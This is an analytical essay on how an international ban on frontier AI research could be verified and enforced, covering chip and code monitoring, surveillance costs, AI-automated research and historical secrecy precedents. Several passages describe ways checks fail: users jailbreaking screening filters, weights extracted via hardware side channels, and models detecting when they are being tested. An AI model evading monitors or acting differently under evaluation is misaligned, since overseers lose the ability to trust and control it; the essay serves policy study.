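The guess is also more plausible for the first years of a ban than for later decades. Today's experts would retire, while new people could teach themselves from already public papers. Inspectors would have to keep identifying these new people, and a list of 500 names would soon be out of date.

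### Small experiments and larger tests

Barnett found that about half of the standard methods in recent models took fewer than eight H100s to develop. That is more hardware than most consumers own, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

MIRI compared Barnett's data with the limits in its proposed treaty. Researchers had developed about two-thirds of the methods with less computing power than 16 H100s, the largest cluster people could keep unmonitored. About two-thirds also took less than 10²² FLOP in total. Even perfectly enforced chip rules would therefore prevent only about a third of this kind of innovation.

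AI developers report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in big models, so a secret team would eventually need to run larger tests, which take more chips and are easier to detect. The November draft allows only approved methods in runs above 10²² FLOP, so academics without a large cluster of their own would have trouble testing other methods above that limit.

A government with hidden chips could run the larger tests in private. MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape the search for existing chips. Running at half speed in one place, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty's legal maximum, in a little over two days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about eight months with 10,000 chips, or less than five days with 500,000. The missing chips would more likely belong to many different owners, and they would wear out over time.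 But the range is wide enough that inspectors could not rule out a serious secret project by pointing to the chips they had found.

Governments would also find it increasingly hard to judge what a secret project might have achieved. MIRI mentions one possible response, which is to run a closely supervised project with about as many chips as a secret one might have. Inspectors could use its results to estimate how far a violator had got. MIRI has not decided whether this is a good idea, because the supervised project would be doing the research that the treaty was meant to prevent.

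### The most promising checks

Scher sorts the 28 measures into four groups. Eight would help to find or deter secret projects. Twelve would apply to organisations that had declared themselves to inspectors, which today's leading AI developers would have to do. Five would check what declared chips were doing. The other three are meant to stop the spread of algorithms, data and AI models capable of research.

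Scher thinks whistleblowing is one of the two measures that would work best against secret projects. Inspectors would rely on employees, officials or suppliers who already knew about a violation and wanted to report it, so they would not have to watch anybody. Scher and colleagues would forbid retaliation, cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented reporting, and offer asylum to informants and their families. Governments could also pay informants. An American programme for reporting financial crime gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

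Scher considers this one of the least invasive measures. It would probably work better in some countries than in others, because a researcher in a secret military laboratory may be unable to travel or talk to foreigners. Rewards could also cause political trouble, since a government might see them as payments to its citizens for betraying their country.

The other leading measure against secret projects is intelligence gathering. Agencies would watch organisations and individuals with the skills to break the ban, perhaps very closely. They could intercept communications, look for payments that suggest somebody is hiring researchers or renting chips, and recruit informants. To find projects they did not already suspect, they would have to search more widely, and would probably collect information about many people who had done nothing wrong.

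Arms-control treaties have long allowed countries to monitor one another with satellites and other intelligence tools. Scher warns that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres take up much space, and researchers need relatively few of them.

Scher ranks automated code review first for declared organisations. An AI system would read all the code employees wrote, and possibly their experiment logs and research documents. Inspectors would see only its warnings about possible violations, so companies could keep most of their secrets. But the system would still monitor nearly everything employees produced at work. Inspectors would also need to know that the system had seen all the relevant code, that it could review it competently and that nobody had tampered with it.

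Checks on permitted training would be narrower, because they would cover the developers of the permitted models rather than researchers in general. Inspectors would review the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for methods unknown before the ban. Scher values this check because a secret project would want to use the world's largest data centres, nearly all of which would be monitored. The check could not prevent anyone from inventing or using a new method on hidden chips.

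Scher also recommends automated monitoring of inference, to catch people who use AI models to do restricted research. This measure would affect by far the most people. The system would examine users' questions, the tools the model used and its answers, even when the users had no connection to AI research.

Many AI companies already screen conversations for dangerous requests. Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, in Astral Codex Ten, reports that months before a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about the killer's use of ChatGPT. The company decided not to. A treaty would extend this existing kind of surveillance, but companies would also have to prove to foreign inspectors that they were screening everything. Scher thinks proving this would be much harder than the screening itself.

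Some of these measures could begin immediately, because governments already know how to interview people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Checks on chip use need much more research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged in 2024 that most of the methods it covered would take years to develop, but suggested that inspectors could often make up for missing technology if governments gave them physical access to data centres.

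### What Article IX would mean for researchers

Article IX of the draft treaties covers how to verify research restrictions. Each country would have an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules to them and punish violations. The agency would also provide a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident.

International inspectors could interview people who used to do restricted research or worked in similar areas. In the November draft, the United States and China would conduct these interviews, and the researcher's own government could send someone to prevent misconduct. Inspectors could also place permanent auditors inside high-risk organisations. This would not be unusual for a dangerous industry. American nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since 1978, although those inspectors work for the US government, not an international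 body.

The drafts differ on how closely inspectors could monitor researchers. The September version of Article IX on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website would allow them to monitor researchers' "employment status and whereabouts", while the November version refers only to employment status. This is a significant improvement for researchers, because checking where someone works is far less intrusive than tracking their movements.

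Other proposals would go further than either draft. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists surveillance of AI researchers' computers as a measure governments might use. Scher suggests monitoring software on work devices and, lower on the list, secure offices where researchers could not bring their own phones. Scher also includes lie detectors, but notes that scientists have not established their reliability. An innocent researcher could fail such a test, and even if that led only to further investigation, the investigation could damage the researcher's career.

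The weakest part of the November draft may be its rules for inspecting suspicious sites. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the council unanimously approved the inspection. The United States and China would each have a veto, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. They are also the two countries most capable of running a large secret project. Scher's later paper suggests following the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives countries no right to refuse such inspections. No country has ever demanded one under that convention, so it is hard to know how well the rule would work.

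The United States and China would also run their own verification programmes, and each would probably trust its own intelligence more than the council. This would reduce the harm from a veto. But without an inspection, either government might be unable to prove its suspicions to anyone else.

### Research in countries that refuse to join

A country outside the agreement could legally keep improving algorithms. MIRI worries that researchers would move there, and that even a few experts could greatly help its AI projects. Members of the agreement might also secretly fund research there. At the extreme, better algorithms could cancel out the members' advantage in chips, although MIRI thinks this would take a country with little computing power many years.

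MIRI's main defence against research in countries outside the agreement is to deny those countries chips and chipmaking machines. The ban on assisting restricted research would also cover members' citizens abroad. Members would discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to these countries, and anyone who moved there to continue forbidden work would risk arrest. MIRI would also offer former AI developers funded jobs in safer fields. Scher and colleagues compare this to a centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects.

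Paying researchers to change fields seems a good idea, because it would make them harder to recruit without restricting anyone's freedom. Travel limits are more troubling. A government can misuse the power to stop scientists from leaving because of what they know, and a court would have difficulty reviewing such a decision if that knowledge were secret.

None of these measures would stop ideas from crossing borders. A researcher in a country outside the agreement could publish a better training method online, and people everywhere could read it within hours. Members could punish their own citizens for using it, but they would have to censor the internet to stop them from reading it. MIRI's export controls would still make the method less useful in the researcher's country, but they would do less to prevent its use on hidden clusters elsewhere.

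If a country came close to building ASI, members would start with sanctions and might progress to cyberattacks or the seizure of its hardware. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, MIRI accepts that military force might be necessary and cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. MIRI doubts that many leaders would let a dispute escalate that far, because a government that understood the danger would not want to build ASI.

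That argument depends on governments agreeing about the danger. MIRI acknowledges that a leader who thought AI would probably bring great wealth but might cause a disaster could still decide to take the risk. Force would also be a poor response to algorithm research alone, because bombing a data centre would destroy the chips, but the researchers' ideas could survive on a memory stick.

### The fear of a global police state

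The most serious objection to this kind of enforcement is that a long halt might require oppressive power on a global scale. Matthew Barnett (not Peter Barnett of MIRI) and Nora Belrose both raised it in 2023, during the debate about pausing AI that Alexander reviewed.

Matthew Barnett distinguished between moratoria that governments or scientists soon lift and those that become permanent. Biologists stopped certain recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, for example, but only briefly. By contrast, a 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to a treaty in 1963, and bans on human cloning have no obvious end. A short pause can also become a long one. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear power programme for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to abandon nuclear power.

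For a similar reason, he expected a halt on AI to last. If companies had to prove a new model safe before releasing it, they might fail for decades, because a capable model could hide its intentions. Meanwhile, unused chips would accumulate and make lifting the halt seem more dangerous. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

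A halt that long would be difficult to enforce. Countries have never managed to eliminate tax havens, and AI could make a country far richer than low taxes do. Matthew Barnett concluded that a lasting halt would probably need a world government to stop countries from defecting. That government would also have to watch more and more people. He calculated that even if a ban made computer hardware about ten times as expensive, ordinary progress could bring the price back down in about a decade. Algorithms also improve through small experiments and shared ideas, so stopping that progress would mean policing what people normally consider free speech.

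He was uncertain about this conclusion and accepted that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state. But he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was too weak to justify building a police state. He also feared that the distrust and corruption a police state created would outlast the halt, much as communist rule continued to affect politics in eastern Germany after reunification.

Belrose doubted that countries would ever agree to a worldwide halt. If only some of them stopped, she expected the least cautious researchers to move to the others. She thought enforcing a halt everywhere would be even worse, because the institutions required might make a permanent global tyranny more likely.

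### MIRI's replies

In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the book's website, MIRI replies that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology, and that they have banned chemical weapons and limited nuclear arms without becoming totalitarian. MIRI also argues that a halt would not have to be very invasive if it began now, because the most advanced AI still needs an extraordinary number of chips. It concedes that if chips and algorithms keep improving, a laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development in ten years, and it wants to stop both improvements before that happens.

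This is a good reply to Matthew Barnett's argument about falling costs if the ban on research works. If a ban cut algorithmic progress to a tenth of its usual rate and chips also stopped improving, the treaty's 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single chip after about 25 years instead of two and a half. Inspectors could then leave home computers alone for a long time.

But governments might need to watch researchers closely to cut progress that much. The ban would spare most people from surveillance by concentrating it on a smaller group. If that group is the 5,000 people at leading AI companies, who could change jobs, the loss of liberty may be tolerable. The loss would be much greater if governments had to watch everyone who knew how to train a model.

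The comparison with nuclear weapons also has limits. Inspectors can follow uranium from the mine to the power station without watching anyone who uses the electricity. AI chips run many kinds of programs, so inspectors have to find out what each large cluster is running. Research is even harder to separate from ordinary life, because people do much of it by reading, talking and writing code.

Alexander makes a stronger case that governments could regulate chips without creating a surveillance state. He defends Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development together. Chip factories and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, much like companies that make addictive medicines. He estimates that the chip industry would go from an average level of regulation to being more heavily regulated than about 95 percent of American industries,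 but that most people would hardly notice.

Alexander's argument does not show that a research ban would be equally harmless. Plan A would require companies to publish their training research, whereas MIRI would make some of that research a crime. He points out that enforcing a ban can do more damage than the ban itself. For example, American police began raiding homes without knocking and searching people on the street to stop cocaine use. A research ban could lead to similar problems because people can do the research in private, while chip regulators mainly deal with large companies.

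MIRI proposes safeguards beyond the limits on interviews. Inspectors would have to protect confidential information, and automated systems could keep most private data away from human reviewers. But under the November draft, the technical body would have to give everything it learned to both the American and Chinese governments. American and Chinese researchers alike might reasonably worry about what the Chinese government would do with records of their interviews.

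Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Even well-meaning officials might apply the rules badly and damage work meant to stay legal. These risks don't require a world government, since an ordinary government could accuse a critic of forbidden research and use secrecy to hide how weak the evidence was.

MIRI also replies that power might become even more concentrated without a halt, because a handful of people could control an ASI. Barnett and Scher add that an internationally coordinated halt carries less risk of authoritarianism than other ways of imposing one. Alexander thinks power could become dangerously concentrated even if nobody built an all-powerful system. One company might dominate AI as Google came to dominate internet search, and collect much of the income that now goes to workers. Its government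 might then take over the company or gradually merge with it.

These dangers are real, and critics of a halt have to count them too. But they are better arguments for slowing AI and sharing control of it than for a research ban. Plan A makes research public to try to keep any one company from getting far ahead, since any company with enough chips could then build a comparable model. A research ban might help prevent ASI, but it would also leave knowledge of the best existing methods with the companies that already have it and the officials who inspect them.

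### When would the surveillance end?

MIRI and Matthew Barnett disagree less about a permanent halt than their conclusions suggest. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, MIRI says no, because researchers would probably find much cheaper ways to build AI eventually, or somebody would get around the ban. It guesses that holding technology at its present level forever would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", and it does not want to try.

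MIRI's preferred way to end the halt is to use the time to make people more intelligent through biotechnology, so that future researchers could work out how to build ASI safely. MIRI thinks this has a chance of working, but nobody can say how long it would take. If it took 20 years, the treaty might end before governments had to monitor ordinary computers, but if it took 80, they would probably face the choice Matthew Barnett described.

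The November agreement has no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) and experts agreed that their methods would work for ASI. Those conditions make sense if ASI is as dangerous as MIRI believes, but people could easily disagree about whether they had been met, and officials whose jobs depended on the treaty might be slow to decide that they had.

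A country that withdrew from the halt early would have 12 months to help make its large chip clusters harmless, and other countries could still use force against it if it tried to build ASI. MIRI includes these rules because a departing country could be especially dangerous. But they would also make it hard for voters to end their country's part in the halt, even if they came to think it was a mistake.

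MIRI expects that if the first checks proved inadequate, leaders who feared extinction would spend billions of dollars on better verification and, if necessary, accept more invasive methods. It calls this "verification at gunpoint", meaning that other countries would threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any government that could not prove its compliance. Leaders less certain of the danger might abandon the halt instead, especially if their voters disliked the surveillance. An authoritarian government would face less resistance at home and might welcome an excuse to watch its scientists more closely.

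## What happens once AI systems do the research?

The 2025 draft treaties would enforce their research limits mainly by checking on people, through interviews, employment records and whistleblowers. This could work while few people can advance frontier AI, because a government would struggle to recruit many of them in secret.

In *The Closing Window*, MIRI's Peter Barnett explains that a halt can leave existing models in use only because they are not "catastrophically dangerous". A model meets that description if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. A model that was good enough at AI research would therefore qualify, and governments would have to control who ran it as well as who trained it.

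### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. When the company asked 130 research staff in March how much they produced with its best model compared with no AI, the median answer was four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

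Claude has also become good at running experiments. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 the best model made the code three times as fast, and by April 2026 a newer one made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Real training code has less room for improvement, so these figures exaggerate what Claude could do for a large training run. But faster code would help a small hidden cluster finish an illegal run sooner, even if the run needed the same number of operations.

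People are still better at deciding what to study. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong turn and asked Claude what it would have done next. A second copy of Claude, shown how the work turned out, rated the suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, that figure was only about 20 percent. In another project, Claude agents designed all the experiments on an AI safety problem and did far better than two human researchers. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

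The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

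This estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

If algorithmic efficiency improved at twice its historical rate, it would grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, and a compute cap's hundredfold safety margin would last about two years instead of four. This is only an illustration, because METR measured capabilities, not algorithmic efficiency.

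Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

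Governments could easily learn about such a change too late. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the same report and admitted that the true figure might be higher.

OpenAI sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a better than 60 percent chance that a model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028.

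In late 2026, people still direct the research, but AI does much of the work. If governments adopted the treaty's 2025 wording now, people could legally keep running models that already speed up AI development. The treaty would still forbid using those models for restricted research, but interviews and employment records would do little to reveal violations.

### Progress without more chips

With human researchers, a freeze on the growth of compute might make a hundredfold margin last seven to 15 years. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models what would happen with a fixed amount of compute if AI systems replaced the researchers. In its scenario, a company replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems that are just as capable and think 30 times as fast. Better software then provides more AI labour, which produces still better software.

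Progress speeds up or slows down according to this rule:

**next doubling time = last doubling time × 2ˣ, where x = p × (1 ÷ r − 1)**

The doubling time is how long software takes to become twice as efficient. *r* is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when the total labour spent on research doubles, and *p* measures how much extra labour helps when many researchers work at once. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is 1.2, which would make each doubling about 6 percent quicker if *p* were 0.5. With the same *p* and an *r* of 0.8, each doubling would take 9 percent longer. They think *r* is probably above 1 at first but would fall as software approached its physical limits.

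They estimate a 60 percent chance that such a company would make more than three years of progress in under a year, and a 20 percent chance of more than ten. Three years of progress at recent rates means a thousandfold increase in effective compute. The whole increase would have to come from better software, since the number of chips would stay the same. That much progress would eliminate a hundredfold margin in less than a year.

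Davidson and Houlden call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers. Like the Cobb–Douglas model of human research, the calculation could understate how much a shortage of chips would slow the work. They assume that the company keeps all its chips and never pauses for safety checks. A secret project would have far fewer chips than the company, though a government that openly broke a halt might have as many.

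To estimate how far software could improve, Davidson and Houlden assume that training an AI able to replace researchers takes 10²⁸ FLOP, ten thousand times the cap in the draft treaties. If a halt began before anyone trained such a system, and algorithms became three times more efficient each year, it would take more than eight years for the training to fit within the cap. If the halt began afterwards, the cap would not stop anyone from running the system. The timing of a halt might therefore matter more than the level of the cap.

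### Why small clusters would matter

Developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but Barnett points out that a cluster of only a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. The largest cluster that the drafts leave unmonitored, 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, has about 1.3 terabytes, so it could just hold one of these models.

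One such 16-chip cluster would not match a laboratory. Davidson and Houlden's example has 30,000 AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed, far more than 16 chips could support. But 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents, the low end of MIRI's guess, could run 625 copies of an AI system at 16 chips each, and each copy could work on several tasks at once.

Scher warns that AI systems are much harder to detect than human researchers and very easy to copy. Once they are good enough, a secret project may need only computing power. A government with a capable model and hidden chips would need to recruit few experts, leaving fewer people for inspectors to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher expects criminal penalties to discourage most forbidden research, but that assumes most researchers are humans who could be imprisoned.

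### Controlling what models do

Users might evade the obvious response, automated screening of what they ask AI models to do, by disguising their work. People already do this when they "jailbreak" a chatbot by wording a forbidden request so that its filter misses it. Even honest requests would be hard to screen, because a team training a model to read X-rays, which the November draft permits, would ask for much the same programming help as a team building a better general-purpose model.

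Screening also works only on chips that inspectors monitor. Scher thinks it would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every cluster able to run such a model. The drafts' limit of 16 unmonitored chips might then be too high, and governments might have to monitor the small machines that MIRI hoped to leave alone.

Governments could make chips run only approved models instead of judging each request. Scher favours a list of permitted models over a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can reliably prove that a model is unable to do AI research. Developers could try to remove that ability by filtering the training data, making the model "unlearn" what it knows or training it to refuse, but Scher says none of these methods is robust yet. The chips would also have to prove which model they were running without revealing companies' secrets. The nearest precedent is software meant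 to stop people copying films and music, which has a poor record.

A strict list might also deprive people of many of the benefits that MIRI wanted to preserve by leaving existing models in use, because the models that help most with AI research are also among the best at ordinary programming.

Preventing anyone from training such models would be safer. Scher suggests that a rule might limit code to 5 percent of a new model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Inspectors can measure the share of code more easily than a model's abilities. But a low score would not prove much, because testers may fail to find the best way to use a model, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. The rule would also not cover existing models.

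For those models, governments could try to stop the weights from spreading. A secret project would need both the weights and unmonitored chips, so denying it either one would be enough. Companies could improve their security and stop releasing the weights of their strongest models, and governments could restrict exports. This has some precedent in software, since the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, added hacking software to their control list in 2013. Scher doubts, however, that company security would withstand an attack by a well-resourced government.

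Preventing the training of new research models seems the most useful of these measures, because the others depend on finding almost every small cluster or keeping a file secret indefinitely. It is also the measure with the least time left to put in place, if METR and Anthropic are right about how much current models already help with research.

### Watching machines instead of people

Automated research might make part of a ban easier to accept. Scher notes that monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people that way. A company could record every experiment an AI agent ran and every line of code it wrote without following researchers home or giving them lie detector tests. Inspectors would also have more to examine, because an AI agent leaves digital records of work that a person might do in their head.

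This advantage is greatest inside AI companies, where agents can work for hours without a person. It is smaller for members of the public, because their questions would still be under surveillance even if a machine read them. It does not extend to a secret project, which would not show inspectors its records.

### What governments could not undo

Barnett lists 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI later and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

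| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new approaches to AI and gains from inference; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of a model that can operate and spread without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; training across many small clusters; failure of research restrictions; public dependence on AI; changes in the balance of power between countries |
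| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; governments' refusal to accept inspections; a lack of credible enforcement |

Three of the four reversible problems are political. A new government could agree to inspections, but it could not undo the discovery of a better training method.

Some of the problems also reinforce one another. According to Barnett, if research restrictions fail, algorithms will improve, and better algorithms may lead to a dangerous model. Once a model can do AI research, restricting human researchers becomes much less effective, so algorithms may improve even faster.

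Deleting the model would not solve this if Barnett is right that a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Developers normally train a model on many chips at once and save its weights repeatedly, so many copies exist before training ends. Even if a tamper-proof log recorded all of them, someone might extract the weights by measuring the hardware's physical behaviour, such as its power use, and this would be easier for the developer than for an outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and says that governments should at least monitor what the developer runs afterwards.

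This is a strong argument about trust between governments, though deletion could still be useful. Deleting the known copies would make the model harder for most people to obtain, and anyone with a hidden copy would still need chips to run it. But a rival government that suspected a hidden copy would have reason to keep its own copy.

The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and the definition behind them is broad. It includes models that somebody could modify to help build a dangerous one, so one could reasonably argue that some published models already qualify. Barnett admits that nobody knows how to measure when a model meets the definition and recommends that governments act early. For example, they could require companies to report how far they have automated their research.

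### Proposals to ban recursive self-improvement

American politicians have begun to propose restricting AI systems instead of human researchers. On 6 November 2026, the day after METR published its assessment, Representative Greg Casar of Texas posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that Casar later said a "skinny bill" on this subject alone would be an important priority for the next Congress and might win Republican support.

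When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a broader bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September. It would forbid developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason objects that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement and that this trait would cover AI already in use. The sponsors' own press release said today's models can automate research to build smarter AI.

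Representative Ro Khanna of California is planning a somewhat different bill. According to Stan (2026), *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, it would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves. It would also place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory. Khanna consulted METR and MIRI.

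A workable definition will be hard to write. If a law banned only AI that built its successor without human involvement, a company could evade it by keeping one employee to approve each step. A ban on any model that could greatly speed up research might outlaw most good programming assistants. Lawmakers could instead limit how much AI may speed up a company's progress, as Anthropic's own threshold does, but that limit would be hard to enforce. METR had 11 weeks of unusual access and still could not say whether the speed-up was 1.1-fold or 2.9-fold, so a company near the limit could dispute almost any accusation.

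Even a perfectly enforced ban would slow research without stopping it. If METR's central estimates are right, Anthropic now improves its models at twice its earlier pace, and AI help accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Without that help, the pace would be about 1.2 times the earlier one, or 40 percent slower than now. Human researchers could still make a compute cap less effective by improving algorithms, as they did before 2025. The ban would do more to prevent the much faster progress that Davidson and Houlden describe.

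A ban on automated research would limit people's freedom less than MIRI's research restrictions, because people could still study algorithms and publish their findings. The existing bill would go further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate it and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Because the bill forbids possession, someone who kept a powerful open model on a private computer might be breaking the law without doing any AI research. A narrower bill could avoid this by banning the use of AI systems for frontier research inside large companies, where auditors could check the records.

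## Have limits on research and publication worked before?

Scientists and governments have limited research or its publication several times, most often in nuclear physics, cryptography and biology. Nobody has tried to get rival countries to stop a whole field of commercially valuable research for decades, as MIRI proposes. But the older cases show which conditions helped a limit last.

| Case | Restriction | How long it held | What got out | Main costs |
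|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939–40 | Physicists withheld results | A few weeks in 1939; from mid-1940 until after the war | Key measurements in 1939, another discovery in June 1940 | Delayed credit, thinner journals |
| Atomic Energy Act | All data on nuclear weapons, unless declassified | Since 1946 | Ideas behind the hydrogen bomb, in 1979 | A court order silenced a magazine for over six months |
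| Cryptography | Papers, patents and software exports | Roughly 1977 to 2000, with many gaps | Nearly all the important methods | Researchers censored themselves |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Patent applications | Since 1951 | Unknown | Inventors rarely receive compensation |
| Recombinant DNA | Certain gene-splicing experiments | About seven months | No known violations | A short delay |
| Gain-of-function research | Federal money for certain virus experiments | Three years | The pause did not cover private or foreign work | Interrupted projects |

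In the nuclear, cryptography and patent cases, the limits mostly applied to publication, and research continued, often in secret. Only the two pauses in biology stopped experiments.

### The fission papers

In January 1939, physicists in New York learned that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If each split released more neutrons, those could split more atoms in a chain reaction, perhaps an explosive one. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, wanted colleagues outside the dictatorships to keep their results secret. Under the plan described in Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), physicists would still send papers to journals, to prove who had made a discovery first, but editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

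Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered publication basic to science. He and Szilard both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst. Fermi eventually agreed to follow the majority. Leading British physicists and a group in Washington also agreed to cooperate, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. The team doubted that everyone would keep such a pact, and feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke it. In April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each split nucleus released. Weart found that their paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

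A second attempt worked much better, because by then Germany was conquering France. Szilard had already persuaded a few colleagues to hold back papers. Then, in June 1940, two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection with bombs published the first step towards making plutonium. Other scientists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee to review papers on fission before journals printed them. Within weeks, the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without government involvement. The papers on the discovery of plutonium did not appear until April 1946, according to APS News (2024).

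One of the withheld results was Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own measurements that carbon was unsuitable. They turned to a rare form of hydrogen instead and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is the best evidence that withholding a single result can hold back a rival for years, though it worked only because the rival also made a mistake.

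The secrecy also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to start a Soviet bomb project.

Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates. Szilard had suggested paying young physicists, who had no reputation yet and would lose the most by not publishing. Time reported that the *Physical Review* came out once a month instead of twice during the war because there was so little new research that wasn't secret.

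### Information that is secret from birth

After the war, Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent. The Atomic Energy Act restricts "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on producing the material for them, unless officials declassify it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted even if someone works it out without access to government files.

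The main test came in 1979, when a small magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine argued that the information was already public. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin disagreed and blocked publication. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since it takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought the article might save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from "blind alleys".

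Warren's main reason was what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly silencing the magazine would damage free speech, but a later court could correct the mistake, whereas wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war. MIRI argues similarly that setting a compute cap too high is far worse than setting it too low.

The order lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. Meanwhile, others published much of the same information, and the government dropped the case as moot. Higher courts therefore never decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

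Only five countries had hydrogen bombs at the time of the episode, 26 years after the first American test, and few have built them since. The difficulty of obtaining the materials and building the factories probably explains this better than secrecy does. Information about bombs could leak without much immediate effect because no published design let a country do without uranium or plutonium. Better AI algorithms, by contrast, reduce the number of chips a project needs.

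### Cryptography

Cryptography, the science of secret codes, is a closer parallel to AI research because a new method is mathematics or a short program that businesses want and anyone with a computer can use. Until the 1970s, governments and armies did most of the serious work. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, did not want academics to publish methods that it could not break.

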